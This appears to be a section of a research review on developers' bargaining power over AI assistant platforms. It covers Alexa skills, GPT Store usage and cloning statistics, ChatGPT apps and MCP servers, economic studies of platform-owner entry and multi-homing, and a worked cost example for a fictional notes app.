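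In the bargaining model, Google's decision lowered developers' outside option against Amazon without Amazon doing anything. Amazon nevertheless cut its share of sales from 30% to 20% in 2022 for developers earning less than $1 million a year, according to *Amazon Introduces New Alexa Skill Monetization Along with Developer Tools*, an article on the trade site Voicebot. Amazon may have wanted to keep them while Google was sending them away. But the lower commission did little for developers who were losing most of their buyers before payment, and the rewards that had supported some of them kept shrinking.

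### Alexa skills under Alexa+

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in February 2025. In *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025), it assured existing developers that people using the original Alexa would keep all their skills, and said it was working with "select companies" on the new assistant. Some of the half-dozen developers and publishers who spoke to Lowpass in March expected Amazon to let the old skills decline, while others were hopeful or thought it was too early to judge. An Amazon spokesperson replied that Alexa+ would, from the start, support the vast majority of the skills people used, and that customers could ask for others.

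Early in the rollout, Aiir's *Skills on Alexa+*, a notice from a company that makes skills for radio stations, warned that old skills did not seem to work on upgraded devices. At least some have survived the move, since Amazon's current help page, *Access Your Skills with Alexa+*, tells users where to find "Original Alexa Skills" in the new store. Plex, a video-streaming service, shut down its skill on June 15, 2026, and told users their accounts would not change and they could still watch through its own apps.

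Add-ons are the replacement for skills. Users had to ask for most skills by name, and P23 complained that people forgot them because there was no icon to press. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons* explains that users now describe what they want and Alexa+ chooses a service. They no longer have to remember the names of the services Amazon admits, but Amazon's software has more control over which of those services gets the customer. According to Amazon's *Build for Alexa+*, only "select partners" can build add-ons. A hobbyist could publish a skill by passing certification, but now needs Amazon's invitation to reach the new assistant directly.

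Amazon has similarly removed its payment service, Amazon Pay, from skills. In *Deprecated Features*, Amazon directs developers who sell physical goods or services through a skill to have customers link an account and pay the developer directly. P21 could persuade only about 1% of users to take that step. Skills that sell digital products must still use Amazon's own purchasing system.

In *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (July 2026), Amazon offered Alexa+ partners a better option, Amazon Wallet, which charges the card already saved in a customer's Amazon account. Atom Tickets, Cengage, Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit planned to use it by the end of the year. Amazon also announced that it was adopting the Model Context Protocol, so a company with a server for ChatGPT can reuse much of its work on Alexa+. Middleware offered voice developers a similar way to save work.

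### Dependence on the model

Voice developers relied on Amazon mainly for customers, which Nzembayie and Urbano (2025) call distributional dependence in *Generative AI Platforms as Institutional Catalysts of Digital Entrepreneurship*. They use the term capability dependence for a firm's reliance on the supplier of a language model it rents. They write that these firms risk higher prices, worse models, and changes to usage policies that could prohibit their products.

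Nzembayie, at Trinity College Dublin, and Urbano, in Barcelona, used public records instead of interviews to follow OpenAI from June 2020 to August 2025. They collected 100 OpenAI announcements, posts on OpenAI's developer forum and the programmers' site Hacker News about 32 events, and evidence on 24 organisations that said they used OpenAI's models. They scored the mood of each discussion from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Two coders worked separately and mostly agreed.

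The average mood was +0.8 in 2020 and 2021, when access to a powerful model was new. Copy.ai, which writes marketing text, was founded about four months after OpenAI announced its first commercial model service, and used its early access to raise money before competitors caught up. Worries about dependence appeared in none of the discussions from 2020 and 2021, 60% of those from 2022 and 2023, and 75% of those from 2024. By the middle of 2025, the average mood had fallen to −0.3.

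The low point came after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI removed access to older models that people had built their work around. It restored them after an outcry, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "we totally screwed up." This is a rare example of a platform owner reversing a decision under pressure. But Hacker News and the forum are open to anyone, so the protest may have come largely from ordinary ChatGPT users, and it is weak evidence of what developers could achieve alone.

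The percentages probably make the worry look more common than it was, because Nzembayie and Urbano picked discussions partly for their relevance to dependence. Their study is also poorly suited to testing whether a multi-platform strategy works, because they define a platform-dependent business as one that cannot practically use several platforms. They still recommend that strategy where other models are good enough. They also recommend that companies put a layer of their own code between the product and the model, so that switching suppliers takes less rewriting, and that they add AI to a product that is useful without it, as Notion did. Harvey, a legal assistant whose core depends on OpenAI's models, is much more exposed.

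The study ended two months before OpenAI announced apps inside ChatGPT, whose developers depend on it for customers.

### Partners who hold back

Six months after that announcement, Bloomberg interviewed companies that had made ChatGPT apps. Its article, *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), described a sluggish start, with more than 300 apps that were hard to find. Small developers complained about the review process. Hanh Nguyen, who runs Fractal, a startup whose tools help non-programmers build chat apps, said that publishing could be a long struggle. She said OpenAI's AI-assisted review sometimes rejected apps by mistake, and a person then had to sort it out. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's "App Store" dream encounters cold reality*, which relays the interviews, also includes OpenAI's response that approvals had become much faster. Elliot Garreffa, co-founder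 of a service that tracks ChatGPT apps, counted nearly 70 approvals in the latest week, or almost 10 a day, compared with three to five a day previously.

Developers still faced uncertainty after their apps were approved. OpenAI treats what people type into ChatGPT as private, so developers had little data on how people used their apps. Garreffa said that businesses often could not tell whether a published app was working reliably or reaching the right people, and that they had no effective way to make it more visible. By contrast, developers on Apple's App Store can test different versions of a listing to improve their ranking. OpenAI acknowledged that "there are areas where the developer experience needs to improve" and said it was working to make the platform more reliable and predictable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

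Some large partners had deliberately limited what their ChatGPT apps could do because they did not want to hand over their customer relationships and payments to OpenAI. Booking's chief executive, Glenn Fogel, told Bloomberg that it was easier to find places to stay on Booking's own site and that ChatGPT sent it little traffic. The ticket seller StubHub did not consider its app an important marketing channel either.

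Booking had a strong outside option in the bargaining model because it would have earned almost as much without the app. It could therefore refuse to let people complete bookings in the chat and lose very little.

OpenAI made a concession on payment that month, scaling back its plan to sell products directly through a checkout in ChatGPT and turning to retailers' own apps. A spokesperson said this would give merchants more control over purchases. Pressure from partners may have contributed, but customers were also wary. In a survey by the advertising company Criteo, 55% of consumers said they were particularly cautious about sharing payment details with AI.

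It is not clear how long the large firms' advantage would last if ChatGPT became a major source of customers. Booking holds back from ChatGPT, which brings it few customers, but still spends heavily on Google advertising, by Fogel's account. Even a company with its own website, brand and millions of customers can depend on a platform for new ones. If big partners keep the most useful features for their own sites, people have less reason to get used to apps in ChatGPT. This probably hurts small developers, who need people to form that habit.

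### Whose accounts these are

Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that few of their participants had first-hand experience of making money or using unreleased features. Their picture of Amazon might have been quite different if they had interviewed someone else in place of P21. They also recruited partly from the stores' current listings, which would omit developers who had already removed their apps.

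People who agree to an interview may be more likely to have a grievance. They may also have reasons to keep quiet, since most of the developers who spoke to Lowpass insisted on anonymity while Amazon was deciding who could build for Alexa+. Fractal and Garreffa's company both serve app makers, and they gain both from ChatGPT's success and from developers' need for help with it.

The companies have answered general questions about their programs, such as why Amazon stopped the rewards or how quickly OpenAI reviews apps, but their employees' accounts of individual decisions are missing. Abdi and colleagues interviewed only developers, who see a rejection or a drop in requests but not the discussion behind it. Amazon's internal messages from the six weeks between P21's rejection and the rival launch would show whether the two were connected.

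## Market data on visibility, fees and competition from the platform

Researchers have collected the public listings of assistant stores to find out how many developers get customers. A listing usually gives an app's name, description and creation date, and sometimes a rounded number of conversations. It leaves out the developer's income and how often the assistant suggested the app. Economists have had better data for older platforms, such as Amazon's marketplace and Google's app store, and have estimated what happens to sellers when the platform owner launches a rival product or changes the terms.

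### Few users for most GPTs

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, collected the 1,038 plugins in OpenAI's first store between the end of new submissions in November 2023 and the store's closure to users in April 2024. A language model sorted the plugins into 21 categories, and just over half fell into five of them, led by data and research, tools, and business. The study had no usage data, so this concentration reflects where developers expected to find customers and may not match actual demand. The links to legal documents were dead for 271 plugins, which suggests that many developers paid little attention to these documents.

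Custom GPTs, which anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could make without programming, were far more numerous. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) analysed about 334,000 of them, the newest from January 20, 2024, ten days after the GPT Store opened. Only 28.5% had had more than ten conversations, and 91% had no rating. The GPTs that OpenAI showed at the top of its categories, twelve in each, accounted for about a third of all conversations. Their placement may have brought them users, or OpenAI may have chosen GPTs that were already popular, and a single snapshot is not enough to tell which. Other GPTs were hard to find because OpenAI published no full index and its search showed twelve results at a time.

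*A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed the market for ten months, mostly through two independent websites that list GPTs. The top 1% of GPTs received 90% of daily interactions. The number of GPTs and creators grew quickly until May 2024 and then levelled off, although use kept rising. Only a quarter of GPTs were ever updated.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports that GPT creation slowed much earlier, after January 19, 2024, perhaps because the market was saturated or creators had no way to earn money. But the study uses a sample of the Beetrove collection, and the newest GPT in Zhao and colleagues' copy of Beetrove dates from one day later. The apparent slowdown may only reflect when the collecting stopped, so the levelling-off in May is better evidence that creators lost interest.

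All these percentages describe only GPTs that outsiders could find. OpenAI claimed more than three million GPTs, but Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* that the largest independent listing had fewer than 800,000 in March 2024. They suspect that many of the rest were private.

Most GPTs were used so rarely that OpenAI could ignore almost any individual creator at little loss. Only the few creators with heavily used GPTs had something to withhold.

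### Copies and disappearances

Copying weakens a developer's position because it gives users, and therefore the platform owner, a substitute. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, a security study from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, searched six assistant stores for copies. They found 3,509 apps whose names imitated a popular app's and 9,575 clones, whose instructions or description nearly duplicated or paraphrased another app's.

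The count of imitated names probably overstates deliberate copying. In a trial run, the researchers took ten of the GPT Store's most popular apps, generated 14,520 variations on their names and found 206 GPTs that matched. Of these, 106 resembled "Python", a programming language, and 69 resembled "Image Generator" or "Logo Creator". Only two resembled "Canva", the one well-known brand among the ten. Clones whose instructions match almost word for word are stronger evidence of copying, since two people rarely write the same long instructions by chance.

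GPTs were easy to clone. Zhang and colleagues obtained the instructions of about 90% of the popular GPTs they tested by asking the GPTs for them, and only 2.6% of those GPTs connected to an outside service. If a developer's whole product was a page of instructions, a competitor could copy nearly all of it. Seven of the twelve GPTs with the most conversations in Zhao and colleagues' data connected to outside services, compared with 3% of all GPTs. The connection may not explain their popularity, because well-known companies are more likely to have such services, but it kept part of the product on the developer's own servers.

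GPTs also disappeared quickly. Of the 10,000 most popular, 2,294 were no longer publicly accessible when Zhang and colleagues tried to open them in February 2024, about three months after OpenAI introduced the format. Their creators may have deleted them or made them private, and OpenAI may have removed some. Listings don't record the reason, which is important for studying bargaining power.

High turnover and unused apps are common on older platforms too. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has had an app store since 2009. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) examined 24,826 of its apps as of September 2025 and found that 32.7% had been removed or delisted. About three-quarters of those still listed had no recorded installations, although the data miss apps that leave no visible trace on a shop's website. Shopify's merchants pay for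 apps, so the lack of a payment system cannot fully explain why most GPTs went unused.

### Revenue sharing for GPTs

When the GPT Store opened, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* announced a revenue program for the first quarter of 2024 that would first pay builders in the United States, based on how much people used their GPTs. In The Information's *OpenAI's Chatbot App Store Is Off to a Slow Start*, published about four months after the store was announced, some developers said they were disappointed by the lack of customers and had received little data about their users. At that time, only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the store, and developers could not charge.

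The program that followed was a pilot. In *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum quoted the company's explanation that a small group of US builders with popular GPTs would receive earnings based on usage, and that it was not accepting more builders. The explanation gave no payment rate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT Store has Left Some Developers in the Lurch*, which summarises a WIRED magazine report, says that most small developers were never admitted to the pilot, including Josh Brent Villocido, whose Books GPT OpenAI had featured at launch. Some developers put advertisements in their GPTs, or affiliate links that pay a fee when a user buys something.

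Later messages on the forum suggest that the program never expanded. When Johannes asked in *Guidance for GPT Store builders outside the US* whether Europeans should expect payment, another user replied that OpenAI was not extending revenue sharing to anyone else. That reply was not an official statement. However, according to OpenAI's current help page, holders of personal accounts, including paying ones, can no longer create or publish GPTs. OpenAI is also retiring the format.

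*Any support for GPT builders with large user bases but no monetization?* is a developer's report of having about a million users and no income after paying for a server for two years. The developer had heard that some people subscribed to ChatGPT's Pro plan just to use these GPTs. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either claim. If they are true, the developer was worth something to OpenAI but had no bargaining power, because OpenAI's published terms paid nothing and one developer's departure would not change them. The usual measure would put this developer's platform dependence at zero because there was no income to lose, even though the developer had lost the cost of the server and two years of work.

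### ChatGPT apps and MCP servers in 2026

The newer apps inside ChatGPT are far fewer than GPTs were, because OpenAI reviews each one and developers have to run a server. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports a crawl of the whole directory on May 4, 2026 that found 888 apps, 32 of them OpenAI's own, up from 122 in December. March added 369 apps, more than the previous three months together, which leaves only about 180 for April and the first days of May. Bloomberg's figure of more than 300 apps, from the article in which developers complained about slow reviews, matches the directory's size at the end of February. The number had probably doubled by the time the article appeared.

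These figures count the apps available. No study has measured how many people use each ChatGPT app, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the top 1% of apps account for 90% of use, as the top 1% of GPTs did. Researchers could not compare stores by use in 2024 either. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen stores but reports different measures for them, including the number of apps for the GPT Store, monthly visits for Poe and monthly downloads for ByteDance's Doubao.

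A little more data is available on MCP servers, the programs behind ChatGPT's apps and many other assistant tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gathered 19,388 public servers, containing 177,436 tools, created from November 2024 to February 2026. Official servers, which companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google publish for their own services, supplied fewer than 5% of the tools but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A small developer who offers a tool for another company's service is therefore likely to lose most of its users to that company, which may not be the assistant platform.

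Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, which count installations rather than how often people use a tool. The figures also exclude connectors that people add inside Claude's own app, where a platform's power over visibility would matter most. Programmers are overrepresented too. Software tools made up 90% of the downloads, and about 80% of uses on Smithery, a commercial directory that records use directly.

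Building a server has become cheaper. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, not counting servers whose developers left no trace of it. Lower building costs mean developers have less to lose to hold-up, but they also create more substitutes, which helps the platforms.

Developers can publish a server without OpenAI's permission and list it in many places. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 155 candidate directories by November 6, 2026, of which 24 were offline or required a login and 23 duplicated others. When *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tested servers listed on Smithery and the official registry, some timed out or returned errors, which suggests that their developers had abandoned them.

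Advertising is a possible source of income for developers whom the platforms do not pay. *Ads for Agents* counted 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, but 107 of them place ads only in chat apps and agent programs, so most are closed to developers whose product is a tool that another company's assistant calls.

### When the owner sells a rival product

Stein's data include a tool connecting AI assistants to Google Calendar, which an independent programmer published on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added its own to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. Nobody has measured how these releases affected the independent tool, though economists have studied many similar cases on Amazon and Android.

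Studies of a platform owner's entry into a market usually compare affected products with similar unaffected ones, before and after the entry. Suppose 10% of photo apps release a major update in a typical month, and the share rises to 12% after Google launches a photo app. Meanwhile, the share among comparable apps in other categories rises from 10% to 11%. That one-point rise should reflect anything that affects both groups, such as a new version of Android, so the estimated effect of Google's entry is the remaining one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate is also wrong if the entry affects the comparison group, for instance because developers move their work there.

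Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu's *Competing with Complementors* (2018) studies Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers. Zhu and Liu recorded more than 160,000 products offered by outside sellers. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 3% of them itself. It tended to choose products that were already successful and to avoid those that took sellers more effort to build up. Compared with sellers of similar products, those who now competed with Amazon became less inclined to expand on the platform. Shipping became cheaper for customers, and demand for the products rose.

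A risk of three per cent in ten months is small for the average seller, but it was larger for successful sellers. A developer deciding whether to invest cares most about what happens after success.

Wen and Zhu, in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019), found that even before Google entered their market, Android developers who faced a growing threat of entry improved the affected apps less and raised their prices, compared with developers who faced no such threat. They appear to have been earning what they could from apps with a limited future. They moved some of their innovation effort to new apps and to apps that Google did not threaten. Because many of the affected apps had similar features, Wen and Zhu suggest that the threat may have prevented some wasted work.

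Google Photos seems to have had the opposite effect. Jens Foerderer, Thomas Kude and colleagues, in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018), followed 6,620 apps around its launch in 2015. They estimate that photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps that Google's entry did not affect. The launch seems to have made people more interested in photography apps in general, and developers responded to the additional demand. The evidence fitted this explanation better than the idea that developers were racing to keep up with Google. The effect was strongest for larger developers with several kinds of app.

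The two Android results can both be right. A developer who expects Google to enter its market sees only a future competitor, while an actual launch also brings publicity. A threatened developer has little reason to keep improving a simple app that duplicates many others, but a large photography firm can offer features that Google Photos lacks. Both studies measure effort, an imperfect guide to income, since a developer may update an app more often and still earn less from it.

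*Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets* (Zhuoxin Li and Ashish Agarwal, 2017) directly examines how demand changed when Facebook integrated Instagram after buying it. Use of photo-sharing apps on Facebook rose overall, and most of the gain went to Instagram. Large independent apps were little affected, but small ones lost many users. This agrees with Foerderer and colleagues on who benefits, and suggests that an average across all developers can hide heavy losses among small ones.

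### Lower commissions and new rules

Few studies measure what happens when phone app stores lower their commissions. In 2025, Apple paid the consultancy Analysis Group to study developers in the European Union who had moved to terms with lower commissions. Their commissions fell by about ten percentage points, but they left prices unchanged or raised them on more than 90% of their products. Apple has an interest in showing that regulators' demands do not help consumers, and a few months may be too short for prices to adjust. If the finding holds, the developers kept nearly all of the money they saved, which is relevant to their bargaining power.

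A platform owner that loses commission income can try to recover it elsewhere. During the pandemic, some American cities capped the commissions that food-delivery platforms could charge independent restaurants. *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (Li and Gang Wang, 2024) compares restaurants in those cities with restaurants elsewhere. Independent restaurants, which the caps were meant to help, received fewer orders and less revenue, while chains, which still paid the full rate, gained. The caps limited only commissions, so the platforms could still choose which restaurants to recommend. The platforms became less likely to recommend the independents and raised delivery fees for customers.

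Platform owners can also affect developers' income without changing the commission. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refuse. Apps that depend on advertising therefore became less able to target ads based on what people had done elsewhere.

Cristobal Cheyre, Benjamin Leyden and colleagues found in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* (2023) that most developers stayed in the App Store and adapted to the new conditions. Reinhold Kesler found in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* (2022) that apps shifted towards charging users. Apple takes a commission on most digital sales, so a rule it justified on privacy grounds also moved developers towards the kind of income it shares in.

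The heaviest measured losses fell on firms that Apple's rule did not address. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and colleagues studied online shops that found customers through advertisements on Meta's services, which in turn depended on Apple. Those advertisements worked less well after the change. The shops that had relied on them most lost more than a third of their revenue relative to the shops that had relied on them least, and small firms were hurt most.

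### Carrying the results over to assistants

Amazon's habit of entering successful markets is probably the pattern that applies best to assistant apps. OpenAI can see which apps people call and what they ask for, which is better information than Amazon gets from a sale. The products that Amazon avoided suggest that apps requiring continuing specialist work are safer from this kind of competition.

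Apps in ChatGPT are less likely to get the extra attention that helped photography apps. Someone who read about Google Photos and searched the app store would see alternatives listed beside it, but someone who asks ChatGPT to write a document may get one from OpenAI's own tool without learning that another exists. Small apps would then lose users, as they did when Facebook integrated Instagram, and larger apps would benefit less than they did then. ChatGPT could avoid this by offering a choice of apps, as it sometimes does when it makes suggestions.

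Most software developers cannot yet sell anything inside ChatGPT, so they have no prices there to raise if they expect OpenAI to enter their market. The reactions to watch for are fewer updates or a shift of effort to another assistant. If OpenAI introduces a commission, the food-delivery study is a reason to record suggestions and rankings before anyone caps the commission.

OpenAI's launch of Space and its own document apps on September 29, 2026 would make a good test. A researcher could compare notes and document apps with, say, travel apps, before and after that date. The directory that Wang and colleagues copied in May would show which apps existed beforehand. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that links MCP servers to the projects that use them and to the history of their code, which might show whether developers of the affected tools stopped working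 on them. However, those projects belong to programmers, and people who use apps in a chat leave no public record.

Only the platform owners have the most useful figures: how often the assistant could have used each app, how often it did, and what it used instead. With weekly figures, a researcher could tell whether people had stopped wanting an app or the assistant had stopped offering it. OpenAI could go further by randomly varying whether ChatGPT suggests its own tool or an outside one for the same request, then publishing how many people use each.

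## Evidence on offering one app on several platforms

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ChatGPT apps are also available in Claude or Copilot. The best evidence on offering a product on several platforms comes from phone apps and console games, where researchers could compare how the same product performed on each.

### Availability and use

*App Store, Marketplace, Play! An Analysis of Multi-Homing in Mobile Software Ecosystems* (Hyrynsalmi, Mäkilä and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the listings of 857,411 apps from Apple's App Store, Google Play and Microsoft's store for Windows phones. It found that 14,451 developers, 6.8% of the total, had apps in at least two stores, and only 592 had apps in all three. Only 1.8% of apps appeared in more than one store when the publisher's name had to match exactly, and 3.2% did with the loosest matching that still seemed reliable. Exact matching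 misses some cases because publishers can use different names in different stores, as Rovio, the maker of Angry Birds, did in Microsoft's store. In a 2014 count, the app-data company Appfigures found about 11% of 506,742 developers in both Apple's and Google's stores.

These counts give a hobbyist with one unused app as much weight as Facebook. In 2012, more than half of the developers in each store had published only one app. A later paper by Hyrynsalmi, Suominen and Mäntymäki, *The influence of developer multi-homing on competition between software ecosystems*, found that 3% of developers accounted for more than 80% of installed apps, and that these developers commonly released on several platforms. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that 85% of the top 5,000 apps in the App Store were also in Google Play.

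An app can be available on a platform and still have almost no users there. *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2020) used January 2013 data on two panels of American adults, 5,000 with iPhones and 5,000 with Android phones. It covered the 1,044 apps from outside developers that at least six people in one of the panels had used. Developers had released about 65% of these apps on both systems, but only 23% had six or more users in both panels, or about a third of the apps released on both. Developers told the researchers that some apps never get discovered on one of the platforms.

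Counting the apps listed for both ChatGPT and Claude would therefore overstate how many developers have a real alternative. The phone figures are also old and cover a period when both app stores were growing quickly.

### What happens to quality

Console games can get worse when their developers move them to another platform. Cennamo, Ozalp and Kretschmer (2018), in *Platform Architecture and Quality Trade-offs of Multihoming Complements*, studied 790 American releases for the PlayStation 3 and its rivals between 2005 and 2010, using review scores for the same game on different consoles. Because they compared each game only with itself, a big budget or a good story could not distort the comparison.

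Game scores run from 0 to 100 and average about 70. Games that reached one of the simpler consoles after coming out elsewhere scored 5.3 points lower there. The PlayStation 3 was harder to program because its processor had seven specialised cores with their own programming language, and games released on all consoles at once scored about 2 points lower on it. A late release lowered a game's score on the PlayStation 3 by only another 1.4 points. The researchers' explanation is that developers had to rework their code properly for that console, and a delay gave them time to do it.

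Cennamo and colleagues estimated that late releases on simpler consoles lost 24% of sales. They calculated this from review scores, using their estimate that a one-point difference in score is associated with a 4.5% difference in sales. Licensed middleware did not prevent the loss of quality, and late releases that used it lost even more quality. The PlayStation 3 was difficult to develop for and had only 18 exclusive games from outside developers, compared with 189 for Nintendo's Wii, but it had most of the ten best-reviewed exclusives of its generation. Developers who specialised in it made better use of the console.

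An assistant app probably loses less from being offered on several platforms, because most of it runs on the developer's own server. The risk is in the parts that depend on the assistant. One model may misinterpret a tool description that works with another, and a developer who wants one interface for every assistant may have to leave out the best features of each.

Adapting an app for a second platform can also improve the original version. McCombs School of Business' *Apps Get Better When Developers Diversify* reports a study by Polidoro and Wei Yang of open-source software packages from 2012 to 2018. After a developer put a package on a competing platform, its monthly use on the original platform rose by 2.8% on average and was up 18% within six months. The gain was larger for packages that were harder to adapt, which Polidoro attributes to ideas developers pick up while adapting them.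 Polidoro and Yang compared these packages with similar ones that stayed on one platform, but developers may choose to expand when a package is already taking off, which would exaggerate the estimated effect.

### Taking one MCP app to another assistant

If the developer of Acme Notes, a fictional app in OpenAI's manual, wanted to offer it in Claude as well as ChatGPT, it could easily reuse the app's server and database, because it runs both itself and Claude can connect to the same address. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* advises developers to keep business data and users' saved preferences on servers they control. The reasons are technical, but following the advice also helps a developer who may want to leave ChatGPT.

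Developers can also reuse much of an app's interface across platforms. In January 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced MCP Apps, a shared standard for showing buttons, lists and panels inside a conversation. It claimed that developers could now reach several popular assistants "without writing a single line of client-specific code", but that is true only of features the standard covers. OpenAI also offers functions that work only in ChatGPT, including its payment sheet, access to the user's ChatGPT files, pop-up windows and a way to save what a panel was showing. A developer who uses them has to write a fallback for every other assistant. Middleware can help, as it did for voice apps. Skybridge's *Apps SDK and MCP Apps* describes a framework that keeps to the shared standard and uses ChatGPT's own functions only where the developer chooses.

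Sign-in needs more attention. People can use the same Acme account in both assistants, but the assistants accept different sign-in methods. According to *MCP clients*, a comparison by the software vendor Zuplo, ChatGPT is stricter than Claude. If an app needs a sign-in, ChatGPT requires OAuth, a method in which the user approves access without handing over a password. Each user also has to connect Acme Notes and choose its permissions separately in each assistant, since consent given in ChatGPT has no effect in Claude.

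Acme cannot transfer its position on ChatGPT to Claude. OpenAI holds the app's approval, its place in the directory, its record of use and whatever has led ChatGPT to suggest it, so Acme Notes is new to Claude's users. Acme can reuse only part of its listing. The name, version, description and author go in a general section of the package that Acme uploads, but the category, sample prompts, test cases and release notes go in an OpenAI-specific section. Acme can copy the text and the video, but it has to satisfy another company's reviewers. A checkout on Acme's own website works from any assistant that allows links to it, while an integration with ChatGPT's payment sheet, which OpenAI offers only to selected marketplaces, works only in ChatGPT.

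By July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and several programming tools among the assistants that could show MCP Apps. It did not list Google's Gemini, which supports MCP's tools, so Acme Notes might have to answer in plain text there. When MCP Apps launched in January, Google DeepMind had only signalled interest, according to The Decoder. The community maintains the list, and support changes quickly. In May, mcp-swsd's *Client compatibility*, a small project's record of where its own server works, showed the tools running in the programming tool Cursor without the interface, but by July Cursor was on the list.

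Platform owners' rules on who may publish further limit developers' choice of platforms. In July, OpenAI was not accepting apps with MCP servers from projects that store their data in the European Union, and told developers to use a project without that storage restriction. Alexa+, which also uses MCP, is open only to selected partners. A developer can therefore have a server that works in half a dozen assistants but be allowed to offer it to the public in only one or two.

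### A budget for the second assistant

Under Bresnahan and colleagues' rule, releasing an app on a platform is worthwhile if the number of people on the platform, multiplied by the share who will use the app and the profit per user, exceeds the fixed cost of offering it there. On phones, marketing was the largest fixed cost, ahead of designing the interface. A launch campaign cost about $0.5 million on average, and a developer had to pay for one on each platform. Established firms, such as banks and airlines, could tell their existing customers about the app instead.

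Acme's budget would be much smaller. In the earlier example, it earned $7,000 a month from subscribers who came mainly through ChatGPT. Suppose it has 700 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, of which Acme keeps $8 after running costs. Adapting and testing the app for a second assistant takes 60 hours, and listing and review take another 25. At $80 an hour, plus $3,200 for a modest launch, Acme spends $10,000 on set-up. It then spends ten hours a month, or $800, on changes, retesting and further reviews.

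The second assistant has a tenth of ChatGPT's users, and the app is equally popular there, so Acme can expect 70 new subscribers. A developer ten times as large faces the same fixed costs. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Acme Notes | Developer ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers through ChatGPT | 700 | 7,000 |
| New subscribers through the second assistant | 70 | 700 |
| Monthly income after running costs | $560 | $5,600 |
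| Monthly upkeep | $800 | $800 |
| Monthly result | −$240 | $4,800 |
| Result after two years, including set-up | −$15,760 | $105,200 |

The larger developer recovers its set-up cost in just over two months. Acme loses money every month and would need 100 new subscribers to cover the upkeep, or about 152 to also recover the set-up cost within two years. This is probably why so many small phone developers stayed in one store while the successful ones were in both.

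Acme's real result could easily be worse. Most phone apps available on both systems did not find a measurable audience on both, and some of the 70 people may already pay Acme through ChatGPT. But a small directory is less crowded, so Acme might stand out in it. *Platform competition and strategic trade‐offs for complementors* (2026) examines a similar choice in PC games, where Epic Games opened a store to compete with the dominant one, Steam. Developers reacted in different ways to the new store, which threatened the benefits they got from Steam's large audience but also gave them a way out of the intense competition there.

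Upkeep is the hardest item to estimate. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* has entries for seven of the first eight months of 2026. In June users got new controls over when apps ask for permission, in July OpenAI deprecated an old setting for hiding tools from the model, and in August it changed how some apps can handle sign-in. Many of these changes were optional. Most changes to an app's tools need no new submission, but Acme has to keep a test account ready for reviewers and upload a new package to change its listing. If AI coding tools halved all the labour, the second version would make $160 a month and recover its set-up cost after 41 months.

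Acme might still want the second version as insurance. If OpenAI removed the app, Acme would lose subscribers worth $3,500 a month, or $2,800 after running costs. Suppose half of them would stay because they could reach their notes through the other assistant. That would save $1,400 a month, or $33,600 over two years if the removal came on the first day. To justify the second version's two-year loss of $15,760, Acme would have to put the chance of an immediate removal at about 47%. A later removal would leave fewer months of income to save, so the chance would have to be higher.

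Acme can instead wait and build the second version only if it needs one. It would then lose some weeks of sales and some users to substitutes, but it would not have paid for years of upkeep. This works only if Acme avoids features that exist only in ChatGPT and can tell its users where it has moved. Better terms from OpenAI would be a further benefit, but the bargaining models suggest that a developer who accepts published rules should not expect them.

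A platform that is short of apps may pay developers to make a version for it. Microsoft paid small bounties for apps on its Windows phones, and reportedly up to $100,000 to selected developers. Bresnahan and colleagues say the payments did not attract developers' best work, and Windows phones disappeared from the American market anyway. A bounty can cover a developer's costs, but it doesn't give the developer a lasting alternative platform.

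### Other defences

When phone app stores were new, Salminen and Teixeira (2014), in *Fool's gold?*, used developers' comments in online forums to describe seven conflicts with platform owners, including biased promotion, rejected apps, limits on how developers could charge, and copying of good ideas. They proposed six responses, including releasing on several platforms so that a developer rejected by one store can try another. They warned that every new platform has its own rivals, and that a small developer can make fewer attempts than a large one. They based the responses on forum comments they had selected and on reasoning about the market, and did not test whether any of them worked.

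Another suggestion was to build apps for paying clients, who then take the risk. This is consistent with the interviews, in which agencies were among the happiest with Amazon.

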